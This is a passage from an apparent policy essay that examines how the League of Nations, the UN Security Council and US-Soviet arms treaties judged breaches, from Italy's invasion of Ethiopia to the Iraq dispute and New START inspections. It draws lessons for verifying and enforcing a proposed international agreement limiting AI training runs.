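Carlo Schanzer of Italy and Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia thought it dangerous to let each state decide for itself when to start a blockade. According to Taylor, Beneš argued that only the Council had the authority to decide whether a breach had occurred, and that it could then order members to impose penalties. The Dutch delegate insisted that each state should be free to judge for itself. H. A. L. Fisher of Britain and Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who represented South Africa, supported him. Cecil added that, because a blockade with gaps achieves little, each member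 had a moral duty to work closely with the rest once the Council or the Assembly had told them it was time to act.

Japan's delegate, Oka, argued that a sovereign state should keep the right to make its own decision, but that the Council should centralise executive decisions so that members acted together. In effect, he wanted governments to decide whether a member had complied and the Council to direct the response.

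On 4 October 1921 the Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions as provisional guidance. The Evening Post, a New Zealand newspaper, later printed their text in *Economic Sanctions* (1935). Resolution 4 settled the main question as the Dutch had wanted, by requiring every member to "decide for itself" whether another had broken the Covenant. Under Resolution 10, the Council would recommend a plan for joint action when a case arose. It could also state its opinion that a member was guilty and send every government its reasons, with an invitation to act. The Blockade Commission had suggested that the Council should "fix" the date on which sanctions began, but the Assembly changed this to "recommend", which left threatened neighbours free to act sooner.

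The Assembly also voted to amend Article 16 itself. Under the new text, printed in Finch's *Proposed Amendments to the Covenant of the League of Nations* (1922), the Council would give an opinion on whether a breach had taken place, without counting the votes of the accused state or the state under attack. Neither MIRI draft has such a rule. But the Council's view would still have been only an opinion, and the amendment never received enough ratifications to enter into force.

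### Why there was still a duty to act

Resolution 4 looks contradictory because it left each member to decide for itself whether a breach had occurred, but also stated that members could not neglect their duties under Article 16 without breaking the treaty themselves.

Article 16 required League members to cut off trade and financial relations with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. Resolution 4 let each government decide for itself whether this had happened. A government that honestly thought a border clash fell short of war could lawfully go on trading, but one that acknowledged a breach and did nothing would itself be breaking the Covenant. A Council committee also wrote in 1935 that when a member invoked Article 16, every other member had to consider the circumstances.

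But the promise was weaker than it sounds, because no institution could check whether a government that denied a breach was being honest. A government that wanted to keep a trading partner had an obvious reason to deny that partner's breach. Taylor also reads the resolutions as letting each state decide when and how to apply sanctions. Although the Covenant had required members to act "immediately", in practice they could now acknowledge a breach and respond slowly or mildly.

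### The Geneva Protocol

Beneš tried again in 1924, when he and Nikolaos Politis of Greece presented the Assembly with the Geneva Protocol, a treaty that would have made arbitration compulsory and tightened the rules on sanctions. Beneš told the delegates that, under the existing rules, a state wishing to escape its obligations could disregard the Council's recommendations or hope that the Council would fail to reach unanimity, which would leave everyone free to do as they liked.

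To close the first gap, the Protocol would have made sanctions obligatory once the Council named an aggressor and called on the signatories to act, though each would still contribute according to its geography and armaments. The second gap was harder to close because the Council still needed unanimity to name an aggressor, so one member friendly to the aggressor could block the finding. The drafters therefore allowed guilt to be presumed in certain cases. If fighting had broken out and one state had refused arbitration or rejected the arbitrators' award, that state would count as the aggressor unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise. One member friendly to the victim could then prevent an acquittal.

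In *The Geneva Protocol*, Miller (1925) doubted that the presumptions would ever apply, because they depended on facts that the parties would dispute. David Hunter Miller was an American lawyer who had helped to draft the Covenant. Even whether hostilities had broken out could be debatable, as in 1923, when Italy's fleet bombarded the Greek island of Corfu and killed several people after unknown gunmen murdered Italian officers in Greece. The Protocol provided a way to settle the facts for only one kind of violation, a breach of temporary limits on mobilisation, which the Council could determine by a two-thirds majority. For all other violations, the Council would have to investigate, and it could not do that properly and still reach the immediate decision that the Protocol demanded. An earlier international inquiry, into the Russian navy's firing on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank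 in 1904, had taken more than two months.

Miller considered another clause much more useful. If the Council could not name the aggressor at once, it had to order an armistice, by a two-thirds majority if necessary, and any state that refused or violated the armistice became the aggressor. The Council would no longer need to determine who had started the fighting. The same device could work in an AI agreement. A council that could not yet tell whether a training run was illegal might order the developer to pause it and treat a refusal as a breach in itself, though someone would still have to check that the chips had stopped.

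The Assembly recommended the Protocol by 48 votes to none, but it could take effect only after thirteen members ratified it, including at least three of Britain, France, Italy and Japan. A disarmament conference also had to adopt a plan for reducing armaments, and the Protocol would lapse if states then failed to carry out the plan. By the time Miller wrote, sixteen states had signed and only Czechoslovakia had ratified.

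The Labour government that had helped prepare the Protocol lost office in November 1924, and on 12 March 1925 the new Conservative foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the Council that Britain would not ratify it. He thought it unwise to take on more liabilities while some major powers remained outside the League. The Royal Navy would have had to enforce much of any blockade, perhaps against American ships. Chamberlain had other objections, including to compulsory arbitration, but his objection to new liabilities concerned the burden of enforcement and would have applied however the League decided who was guilty.

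The Locarno agreements of 1925 kept one part of the Protocol in a weaker form. In them, the European powers assured Germany, which was about to join the League, that a member's duties under Article 16 depended on its military situation and geographical position. This made it easier for other members to ask for exceptions too.

### Fifty governments judge Italy

Japan occupied Manchuria, in north-eastern China, from September 1931. In February 1933 the Assembly condemned the occupation by 42 votes to Japan's one. But its report avoided finding that Japan had resorted to war in breach of the Covenant, which would have triggered Article 16. No government imposed sanctions.

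The next case, which League members found harder to avoid, began in December 1934, when Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed at Walwal, a group of wells that both countries claimed. Ethiopia asked for arbitration and Italy demanded an apology. The arbitrators, including the two Italy had appointed, eventually found that Ethiopia bore no international responsibility for the clash. Meanwhile, Italy spent much of 1935 shipping troops to its neighbouring colonies, and it invaded Ethiopia on 3 October.

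*Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict*, published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs in 1936, contains the reports and minutes that show how League members reached their judgments. On 5 October the Council asked a committee of six members to study the situation. The committee considered whether a state of war existed and, if so, whether Italy had begun it in disregard of the Covenant, and it reached its answer within two days.

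League members could answer the first question from Italy's own announcements. Its High Commissioner in East Africa had proclaimed that he had ordered his troops to cross the Mareb, the river that formed the border under a treaty of 1900, and official telegrams described bombing raids on Adowa and Adigrat. Members could answer the second from the dates. The Council had been examining the dispute since 4 September, and members could not go to war until three months after its report. Italy attacked before the Council had received even a draft of that report.

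On 7 October the Council's president asked each member in turn whether it agreed with the committee. Ethiopia and the thirteen members that were not parties to the dispute agreed, but Italy did not. The president then noted that fourteen members considered that a war had begun in breach of Article 12. Earlier in the same meeting, the Council had formally voted on a separate report about the origins of the dispute. It recorded only individual opinions on the breach because, under Resolution 4, a Council vote could not decide that question for any member.

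Italy's delegate, Baron Aloisi, complained that he had received the report only that morning and asked for a day to consult his government. The president refused but offered to hear Italy at a later meeting. Aloisi had a point about fairness, but another day would probably have changed little, since the committee was quoting Italy's own communiqués.

Two days later the matter went to the Assembly. Its president, Beneš, had argued in 1921 that the Council should decide for everyone, but he now said that "what is required is the assent of each Government individually" and that he would not propose a vote. Any delegation that disagreed, abstained or had reservations could come to the platform, and he would take silence as agreement. Austria and Hungary spoke against the finding, and Albania later took the same position. By the usual count, fifty governments agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant.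 Together We Learn's *League of Nations Sanctions* gives the result as fifty votes to one with three abstentions, but the minutes record no vote.

Aloisi objected to this too, arguing that a delegation's silence did not prove that it agreed. His criticism is reasonable, because a government that stays silent has not shown that it has looked at the evidence. But the procedure also had the advantage that no government could stop the others, because each judged only for itself. Most formal decisions of the Assembly required unanimity, so an ordinary decision would have given Austria and Hungary a veto, and quite possibly Italy as well.

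Austria and Hungary, the two dissenters, let the harm they expected from a finding against Italy influence whether they made one. Their delegates said little about whether Italy had started a war. Austria's delegate spoke of friendship, gratitude for Italy's help in protecting his country's independence, and the damage sanctions would do to small economies. He also cited the Locarno assurance to Germany. Hungary's delegate said that his government had not had time to examine the documents properly, but he also stressed that losing the Italian market would upset his country's finances.

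Aloisi, defending Italy, went further than they had. He claimed that Ethiopia was the real aggressor and that every state could decide for itself whether its circumstances called for legitimate defence. No agreed rule limits a state that is the sole judge of its own right to use force, and Article XII of the MIRI drafts has the same problem. Aloisi also asked why nobody had proposed sanctions against Japan. Bolivia had a similar grievance about its war with Paraguay, although it supported the finding against Italy. Members that judge each case separately have no obligation to be consistent, and a state they punish can plausibly claim that they singled it out.

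### Sanctions without oil

On 10 October the Assembly recommended forming a committee to co-ordinate the response, and by 19 October that committee had adopted five proposals. Members would ban arms exports to Italy and refuse it loans and credit. They would stop buying almost all Italian goods, and stop selling Italy transport animals, rubber, tin, aluminium and several other metals. Under the fifth proposal they would help one another with the losses. The trade bans began on 18 November.

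Even governments that accepted the finding responded differently. Switzerland had agreed by staying silent, but its delegate then told the Assembly that his country would not join sanctions that endangered its neutrality and would judge those dangers "in the full exercise of our sovereignty". Switzerland banned arms sales to Ethiopia as well as to Italy, and did not join the ban on Italian imports.

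The most important omission was oil, on which the Italian army's trucks, tanks and aircraft depended. The list also left out coal and steel. In early November the co-ordinating committee's smaller working group, the Committee of Eighteen, agreed in principle to add oil, coal, iron and steel, but set no date. The United States produced more than half the world's oil and could have replaced much of what League members withheld. Britain and France also left the Suez Canal open, although Italy's troops were passing through it in full view, as Aloisi himself had pointed out to the Council.

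Britain and France both had reasons to hold back. According to South African History Online, they still hoped to contain Hitler, saw Mussolini as a barrier to German designs on Austria, and did not want to lose his support over Ethiopia. British ministers also feared that an oil embargo might provoke Mussolini into attacking their fleet in the Mediterranean. In December, British foreign secretary Samuel Hoare and French prime minister Pierre Laval proposed a settlement that would have given Italy large parts of Ethiopia. Two months earlier, Laval had promised the Assembly that France would meet its obligations. The plan leaked, and Hoare resigned amid British public outrage, with still no date set for the oil embargo.

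In February 1936 a committee of experts estimated that an oil embargo by all League members would take three to three and a half months to become effective, if the United States kept its own exports at their normal level. Had members stopped oil sales on 18 November 1935, when their other sanctions began, Italy might have run short by early March. Its troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May. No one can know whether a shortage would have stopped them, since the estimate assumed American restraint, which the League could not order. Members lifted the sanctions on 15 July, with Ethiopia under Italian occupation.

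### Whether a common judge would have helped

Letting each member judge the breach for itself was not the main reason sanctions failed. Most governments agreed on the breach within a week of the invasion, faster than many central bodies reach a decision. A binding Council ruling would have legally obliged Austria, Hungary and Albania to join the embargo, which might have closed some gaps. But it would not have added oil to the list, because Britain and France, the governments holding back, had already found Italy guilty. If the Council had also had the power to order sanctions, as Beneš wanted, it would have needed British and French consent to use it.

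Governments that judge breaches for themselves can avoid acknowledging one when doing so would hurt their interests, and then no duty arises. Manchuria may have been typical of the League in this respect, and Ethiopia unusual. This is a fair argument for central determination, but a common body made up of the same governments can be evasive too. In its report on Manchuria, the Assembly avoided the crucial finding as carefully as any single government might have. The UN Charter later gave the Security Council the power to decide for everyone, but its decisions still depend on governments' votes.

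Fifty governments may have found it easier to agree that Italy had broken the Covenant because each could still decide how to respond. If that finding had committed them to an oil embargo and to closing the Suez Canal to Italy, some would probably have been less willing to make it. An AI agreement that attached heavy automatic penalties to every finding of breach would risk making whoever judged breaches similarly reluctant to find one.

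In July 1938, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Finland and the three Scandinavian countries abandoned even the limited duty that Resolution 4 had preserved, and declared that they regarded sanctions under Article 16 as optional. They now claimed the right to decide whether to act even if they agreed that a breach had occurred.

The evidence in 1935 was also very strong. Italy had announced its invasion in its own communiqués, and even its friends did not deny that its army had crossed the border. The owner of a forbidden training run would not announce it, and governments would have to judge it from intelligence that only some of them had. Miller's warning about disputed facts applies better to that situation than to the Italian case.

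## How the UN Security Council decides, and the dispute over Iraq

Each League member had judged Italy for itself. The governments that founded the United Nations in 1945 gave such decisions to one body, the Security Council, and agreed to be bound by it. They also gave five countries a veto. Both choices mattered in the long argument over Iraq's weapons, which ended in 2003 with an invasion that the Council never voted on.

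### The Charter's machinery

Before the Security Council can use its strongest powers, which are in Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, it must find under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". It can then make recommendations or give orders. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting off trade, transport and communications. If the Council considers those inadequate, it can use force under Article 42. All UN members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, including members that voted against them or had no seat on the Council. A government can't legally accept a finding and then choose which sanctions to join, as Switzerland did in 1935 after the finding against Italy.

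The Charter's drafters expected governments to make troops available to the Council through special agreements, but no government has ever concluded one. Instead, the Council authorises willing states to use force, and those states may later disagree with the rest of the Council about when that authorisation ends.

Article 40 resembles the armistice clause that Miller admired in the Geneva Protocol. It lets the Council call for provisional measures before deciding on sanctions. These measures do not affect any party's legal claims, but the Council must take account of any failure to comply with them.

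The Council has fifteen members, and any decision needs nine votes in favour. On everything except procedure, those nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States a veto each. In practice, a permanent member that abstains does not block a decision, and the International Court of Justice accepted this interpretation of the rule in 1971. Seven members without a veto can also defeat a proposal by not supporting it.

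Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and a related clause on regional bodies. Because Chapter VI includes the power to investigate, a permanent member on paper cannot vote on whether to investigate its own dispute under that chapter, but it can veto sanctions against itself under Chapter VII. Members have seldom applied even this limited rule. Argentina did not vote in 1960 on its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires, but clear examples since then are hard to find. A government can avoid the rule by calling the matter a "situation" instead of a "dispute". In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine.

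### What an AI agreement would have to add

Under Article 39, the Council decides whether there is a threat to peace, which is a separate question from whether a state has broken a treaty. Declaring 200 chips late might breach an AI agreement, but the Council would be unlikely to call it a threat to peace. An enormous training run might be a threat even if the country running it had never joined the agreement and so hadn't breached it.

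The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so the Council could treat AI as one. In 1992, its members declared at a summit that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to international peace. In 2004, the Council ordered all states to adopt laws to keep such weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could also treat forbidden training runs as a threat, but it would have no duty to interpret a compute threshold or rule on a missing declaration.

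Parties to an AI agreement would therefore need their own procedure for deciding whether a party has broken it, and a clause for sending the finding and the evidence to the Council. They would also have to agree on what each party may do if the Council does nothing, because their treaty could not change how the Council votes or require it to act.

Alternatively, the Council could write the agreement's limits into a resolution under Chapter VII. States would then owe those obligations to the Council, which could determine whether they had met them. It might also reverse the effect of the veto, as it did in a 2015 resolution on Iran. The governments with the most advanced chips would have to agree to this, because at least two of them, the United States and China, could veto the resolution.

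### Lockerbie and the limits of review

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans in November 1991, and the American and British governments demanded that Libya hand the men over. Libya refused, citing the 1971 Montreal Convention on attacks against aircraft, which lets a state try suspects at home. In March 1992, Libya took both countries to the International Court of Justice.

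The Court finished hearing Libya's request for interim protection on 28 March. Three days later, the Council adopted Resolution 748 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The Council determined that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism by concrete actions, and to respond fully to the demands, was a threat to peace. It imposed an air and arms embargo. Britain and the United States, Libya's opponents in court, voted in favour. In April the Court refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. It reasoned that Article 25 appeared to oblige Libya to obey the resolution, and that Libya's duties under the Charter prevailed over its rights under the Montreal Convention.

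In 1998 the Court held that it could hear the main case, because Libya had filed it before the Council imposed sanctions. The Court had stated in 1971 that it had no general power to review the decisions of UN bodies, but a judgment in this case might have settled whether judges can examine a determination under Article 39. The parties withdrew the case in 2003, after Libya had surrendered the suspects and agreed to pay compensation, so the question is still open.

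Other courts have sometimes reviewed how governments carry out the Council's orders. In 2008, the European Union's highest court annulled a European regulation that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list, partly because nobody had shown him the evidence. The judges stressed that they were reviewing the regulation, not the Council's resolution.

If the Council wrongly found a state to be a threat because of its AI activities, that state would have almost nowhere to appeal. This makes the Council's decisions quick and final, which has some value when a training run may last only weeks. It also means safeguards against error have to come before the decision, through the quality of the evidence and the range of governments that must agree.

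### Iraq's obligations to the Council

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out. In Resolution 687 of April 1991, the Council set the terms of a ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and any materials for nuclear weapons, all under international inspection. The Council acted under Chapter VII in both 1991 and 2002, as Kirgis (2002) notes in *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*.

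These obligations came from the Council itself, so it could judge whether Iraq had met them. In August 1991 it condemned Iraq for a "material breach", a term from the law of treaties. British officials later reviewed seven occasions on which the Council had found Iraq in material breach. They concluded that it had generally done so when it believed Iraq was seriously obstructing the inspectors.

The United States and Britain used these findings to make a further claim, known as the revival argument. They argued that Resolution 687 had suspended the 1990 permission to use force without cancelling it, and that a sufficiently serious breach of the ceasefire revived that permission. They relied on this argument when they bombed Iraq in January 1993 and December 1998. The inspectors left just before the 1998 bombing and did not return for almost four years.

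All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 1441* on 8 November 2002. The resolution sent inspectors back to Iraq with the right to enter any site immediately. Its first paragraph found that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach", and its second offered Iraq "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to submit a full declaration of its weapons programmes.

The argument that followed was largely about paragraphs 4 and 12. Under paragraph 4, false statements in the declaration and any failure to cooperate "shall constitute a further material breach" and "will be reported to the Council for assessment". Under paragraph 12, the Council would meet on receiving such a report "to consider the situation". If every failure was automatically a breach, it is hard to see what the Council had left to assess, yet an assessment might find that some failures were not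 breaches. France and Russia had wanted the text to require the Council to "decide" what would happen next, but the Americans refused, and everyone settled for "consider".

### Who would judge the next breach

The speeches after the vote, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002), show that members still disagreed about what the agreed text meant. US ambassador John Negroponte told the Council that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and that any further breach would return to the Council for discussion. He also said that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop a member state from enforcing earlier resolutions. In the White House's *Press Background Briefing By Senior Administration Officials* (2002), held the same day, an official said that the president had given up none of his authority to act. Officials cited NATO's 1999 campaign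 in Kosovo as a precedent for acting without a Council resolution.

France understood the resolution quite differently. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* describes French and Russian concern that earlier drafts set too low a bar for war and gave the Council too small a role. The French ambassador now welcomed the disappearance of "all ambiguity" and said the Council would meet to evaluate how serious any violation was. Russia's Sergey Lavrov warned members against the "temptation of unilateral interpretation". In Zhang, Lévitte and Lavrov's *Joint statement* (2002), China, France and Russia said that the resolution "excludes any automaticity in the use of force". Mexico and Ireland also told the meeting that any decision on using force belonged to the Council.

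Members even disagreed about who could start the process. Negroponte expected that a member state could report a breach, whereas Lavrov mentioned only the heads of the two inspection bodies. An AI agreement would have to settle this too, because it determines whether a government can start a case using its own intelligence or must first persuade the inspectors.

| Government | Who judges a further breach | If the Council meets but decides nothing |
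|---|---|---|
| United States | Any member state, because a breach is a matter of objective fact | States may enforce the earlier resolutions |
| United Kingdom | The Council, in its traditional view | The government's lawyers were unsure until March 2003 |
| France, Russia and China | The Council, after a report from the inspectors | Nobody may use force |

Britain had sponsored the resolution with the United States, but its lawyers disagreed with the American view of who should judge. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry, later published much of their correspondence in *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*. Four days after the vote, the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, told Foreign Secretary Jack Straw that the key question was whether any Iraqi failure amounted to a material breach "and who was to make this determination". He initially answered that only the Council could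 make it.

Britain and the United States had not settled what would count as a breach either. A Foreign Office paper that month classed a refusal to admit inspectors to a site as a material breach, but not a delay of a few hours, unless Iraq was using it to remove evidence or coach witnesses. Repeated delays would together amount to a material breach. The Americans were moving towards "zero tolerance". Some in Washington expected to know a breach when they saw it, but Britain's defence secretary thought this was no basis for planning. Drafters of an AI agreement should probably be stricter about delays than the Foreign Office was, because a developer can delete or copy a model's files within hours.

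### The Attorney General's advice

Goldsmith sent his formal advice to Prime Minister Tony Blair on 7 March 2003, after hearing the American case in Washington. He accepted the revival argument in principle, but noted that few academic lawyers did. But Britain had always held that the Council must assess whether Iraq had broken the ceasefire. The United States held that each member state could assess this for itself, and Goldsmith knew of no other state that agreed.

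The remaining question was what the Council had decided in Resolution 1441. On one reading, it had determined in advance that any failure to cooperate would be a further material breach. The Council then only had to meet and discuss the matter, and the 1990 permission to use force would revive whatever members said. This reading explains why the resolution uses "consider" rather than "decide". On the other reading, "assessment" meant a real judgment by the Council, and force required a further decision. Goldsmith saw it as an uncomfortable consequence of the first reading that military action could go ahead "even if an overwhelming majority of the Council were opposed". He also had little evidence, beyond American assurances and a couple of telegrams, that France had knowingly accepted that reading.

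He concluded that a second resolution would be "the safest legal course", but that there was a "reasonable case" for going to war without one. He warned that a court might well disagree. The case would also require "hard evidence" that Iraq had not complied, and the inspectors' views would be "highly significant". He rejected a theory that Britain could ignore a veto it considered unreasonable.

Britain, the United States and Spain sought a second resolution. Under their draft of 7 March, Iraq would have failed to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that Iraq had cooperated fully. This would have reversed the usual effect of the veto, much as the Geneva Protocol's presumptions would have reversed the effect of unanimity in the League. Once the resolution had passed, a single American or British veto could have prevented the Council from clearing Iraq.

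The draft resolution never came to a vote. On 10 March, President Chirac announced that France would vote against it whatever the circumstances. Two days later, Blair and Straw concluded that they had no chance of a majority. British ministers publicly blamed France, but the draft would have failed even without a veto, because too few elected members supported it.

Meanwhile, the British armed forces and civil service wanted a clear answer on whether the war would be lawful. On 13 March, Goldsmith decided that the "better view" was that Britain needed no further resolution. Somebody still had to determine whether Iraq had committed a further breach. On 6 March, Blair had told his Cabinet that it was for the Council to decide whether Iraq was cooperating fully. On 14 March, Goldsmith's office wrote to Downing Street that the question of breach was "a judgment for the Prime Minister" and asked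 for confirmation of Blair's view. Blair's private secretary replied the next day that Blair's "unequivocal view" was that Iraq was in further material breach.

The Iraq Inquiry could not establish Blair's grounds for that view. The letters did not mention the inspectors, and he had neither asked for nor received considered advice on the evidence. The Cabinet never saw the exchange. Blair made the determination himself, in a letter of a few lines, although Britain had maintained for years that it belonged to the Council.

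On 17 March, Goldsmith published a short answer to Parliament basing the legal case for war on the combined effect of the three resolutions, as The Irish Times reported in *Lord Goldsmith sets out his advice on legality of action against Iraq*. The next day, two London barristers, Rabinder Singh and Charlotte Kilroy, published an opinion reaching the opposite conclusion, reprinted in MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq* (2003). No court ruled on which view was right. JUSTICE's *Iraq the pax Americana and the law* (2015) explains that American courts treat such matters as political questions, British courts traditionally defer to the government on foreign policy, and nobody could have challenged the decision at the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly could have asked that court for an advisory opinion, which Goldsmith had thought the most likely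 route to court, but it never did.

### What the inspectors found

The UN had two groups of inspectors in Iraq. Hans Blix headed the commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei headed the International Atomic Energy Agency. In January 2003, Blix told the Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and that its declaration of about 12,000 pages left many old questions unanswered. In February, his experts found that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying those missiles on 1 March.

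On 7 March, the day of Goldsmith's advice, Blix reported that Iraq was now cooperating actively but had not cooperated immediately as the Council required. He said he needed months to finish the remaining tasks. His teams had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and revealed that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

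Governments had given the Council a different account, based on their own intelligence. On 5 February, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed members satellite pictures, played intercepted conversations, and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim about the laboratories came largely from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up. Other members could not question him, but inspectors could visit some of the sites that governments had identified, and they found little there.

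The invasion began on 20 March. Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team with British and Australian members, spent more than a year searching the country. In its main report, published in 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, and that his engineers had worked on missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

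Under the strictest reading of Resolution 1441, Iraq may well have committed a further breach, since its declaration was incomplete and its cooperation was late. But the missiles and the gaps in the paperwork were far less serious than the hidden stockpiles that governments gave as their reason for going to war. France wanted only the Council to judge how serious a violation was. The members who asked for more time turned out to be right about the weapons, though some of them also had commercial or political reasons for opposing the war. More inspections would probably have helped whoever judged Iraq's compliance.

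### When a veto ends the monitoring

A permanent member can also use its veto to shut down the body that collects the evidence. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and in 2009 it appointed a panel of experts to report on violations. The eight experts included a Russian and a Chinese national. The Council renewed the panel's mandate every year until 28 March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

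Russia argued that the sanctions were out of date and that the panel had come under Western influence. Russia had wanted the Council to review the sanctions every year. But the panel had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions that Russia had voted for.

The sanctions had no end date, so they remain in force, and any permanent member that supports them can veto their repeal. The panel needed a new vote each year, so one permanent member's veto was enough to end it. Governments that want inspectors to keep working when great powers disagree should therefore give them a mandate that continues until a vote ends it.

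In October 2024, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, described North Korean shipments to Russia of at least 100 ballistic missiles and millions of rounds of ammunition. No veto can stop the team, and its members can share intelligence that they might not have given to a panel with a Russian expert. But Russia and North Korea dismiss it as illegitimate, and all eleven members are Western countries or American allies. Its reports may be as accurate as the old panel's, but they are easier to ignore for a government that does not want to enforce the sanctions.

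### For and against the veto

Defenders of the veto point to the League of Nations, which the United States never joined. Germany, Japan and Italy left the League, and it expelled the Soviet Union. None of the Security Council's five permanent members has ever left the UN. At the UN's founding conference in San Francisco, US Senator Tom Connally told smaller countries that they could defeat the veto but would then have no Charter. He tore up a copy of the draft in front of them.

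The veto also prevents the Council from ordering military action against a great power. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, so using force to coerce one of them could do more harm than most violations it was meant to punish. Likewise, a council that ordered strikes on American or Chinese data centres might start the kind of catastrophe that an AI agreement is supposed to prevent.

One objection to the veto is that the law binds everyone except the five permanent members and the governments they protect. Russia has used its veto to shield itself over Ukraine. In September 2025, the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza for the sixth time, although all fourteen other members voted for it. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto, which may embarrass the government that cast it but does not override the veto. This exemption would be especially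 damaging to an AI agreement because the Council could act against a small country with a secret cluster, but not against the United States or China, the states most capable of a dangerous training run.

The case for the veto is much stronger for enforcement than for finding facts or determining breaches. A body can find that China exceeded a compute threshold without taking military action. The abstention rule in Article 27 reflects a similar distinction, since it lets the Council investigate a dispute involving a great power without that power's consent. An AI agreement could go further and let a majority determine breaches, while leaving decisions on the use of force to a body with a veto.

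In 1945, the governments that sponsored the Charter argued that even a decision to investigate might begin a chain of events that ends in enforcement, so the veto had to apply at that stage. The dispute over Iraq gives their argument some support. In November 2002, France, Russia and China voted for a finding of material breach, on the understanding that it did not authorise war. Four months later, the United States and Britain cited that finding as part of their legal case for invading. Any government that remembers this will want to block findings as well as sanctions, unless the agreement makes clear that a finding does not authorise force or revive any earlier permission to use it.

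## How Washington and Moscow judged each other under nuclear arms treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union could each veto any Security Council action against it, so neither could expect the Council to enforce their nuclear arms treaties. Each government collected evidence with satellites and later with inspectors, raised its suspicions in a joint commission that had no power to rule, and then decided for itself whether the other had complied. MIRI's US–China draft would work similarly if those two countries accused each other. American accusations ended very differently in three disputes, over a Siberian radar, a cruise missile and a refusal to admit inspectors.

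### How the two sides checked each other

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Neither country could send inspectors. Each relied on its own national technical means, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them. Officials from both countries met in a Standing Consultative Commission to "consider" questions about compliance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that the commission could not impose sanctions. It had only two delegations and both had to agree, so it could not rule against either side.

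The commission met in private. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators that this made the exchanges fairly candid, though he conceded that it went against the American preference for openness, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Neither government had to admit a breach when the other raised a concern. In the mid-1970s American delegates asked about a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking missiles during tests, and the activity soon stopped. Soviet delegates complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked the view from space, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

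New START, a treaty signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It also gave them far more information than satellites alone. They exchanged full databases twice a year and told each other whenever they moved a weapon, which produced more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's lifetime, according to NPR's *the U.S. and Russia have no limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it.

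American officials explained New START's inspection procedure to the Senate in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. After each inspection, the team leader and an escort from the host country signed a factual report, and each government kept an original. Inspectors could record anything ambiguous, and the hosts could add their explanation. This gave the two sides a shared record of the facts, but they had no common judge to decide whether either had broken the treaty. The treaty's joint commission, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, was supposed to meet at least twice a year. It could resolve compliance questions and agree on small technical changes (U.S. State Department, *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)*, 2010), but only if both sides consented.

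Each government decided for itself whether the other had complied. Congress requires the State Department to report every year on compliance with arms control agreements, as in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2019). The department also assesses the United States and regularly finds it in compliance. Moscow usually replies through foreign ministry statements. American officials can usefully express degrees of confidence in these reports by calling something a concern, a probable violation or a definite one, whereas a council that votes on a breach normally has to say yes or no.

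A party could also leave without proving a breach. The ABM Treaty and New START both let a government withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, and New START required three.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a large radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors over a wide area. Such radars take years to build, so starting one inland would be an early sign that a country might be preparing a nationwide defence.

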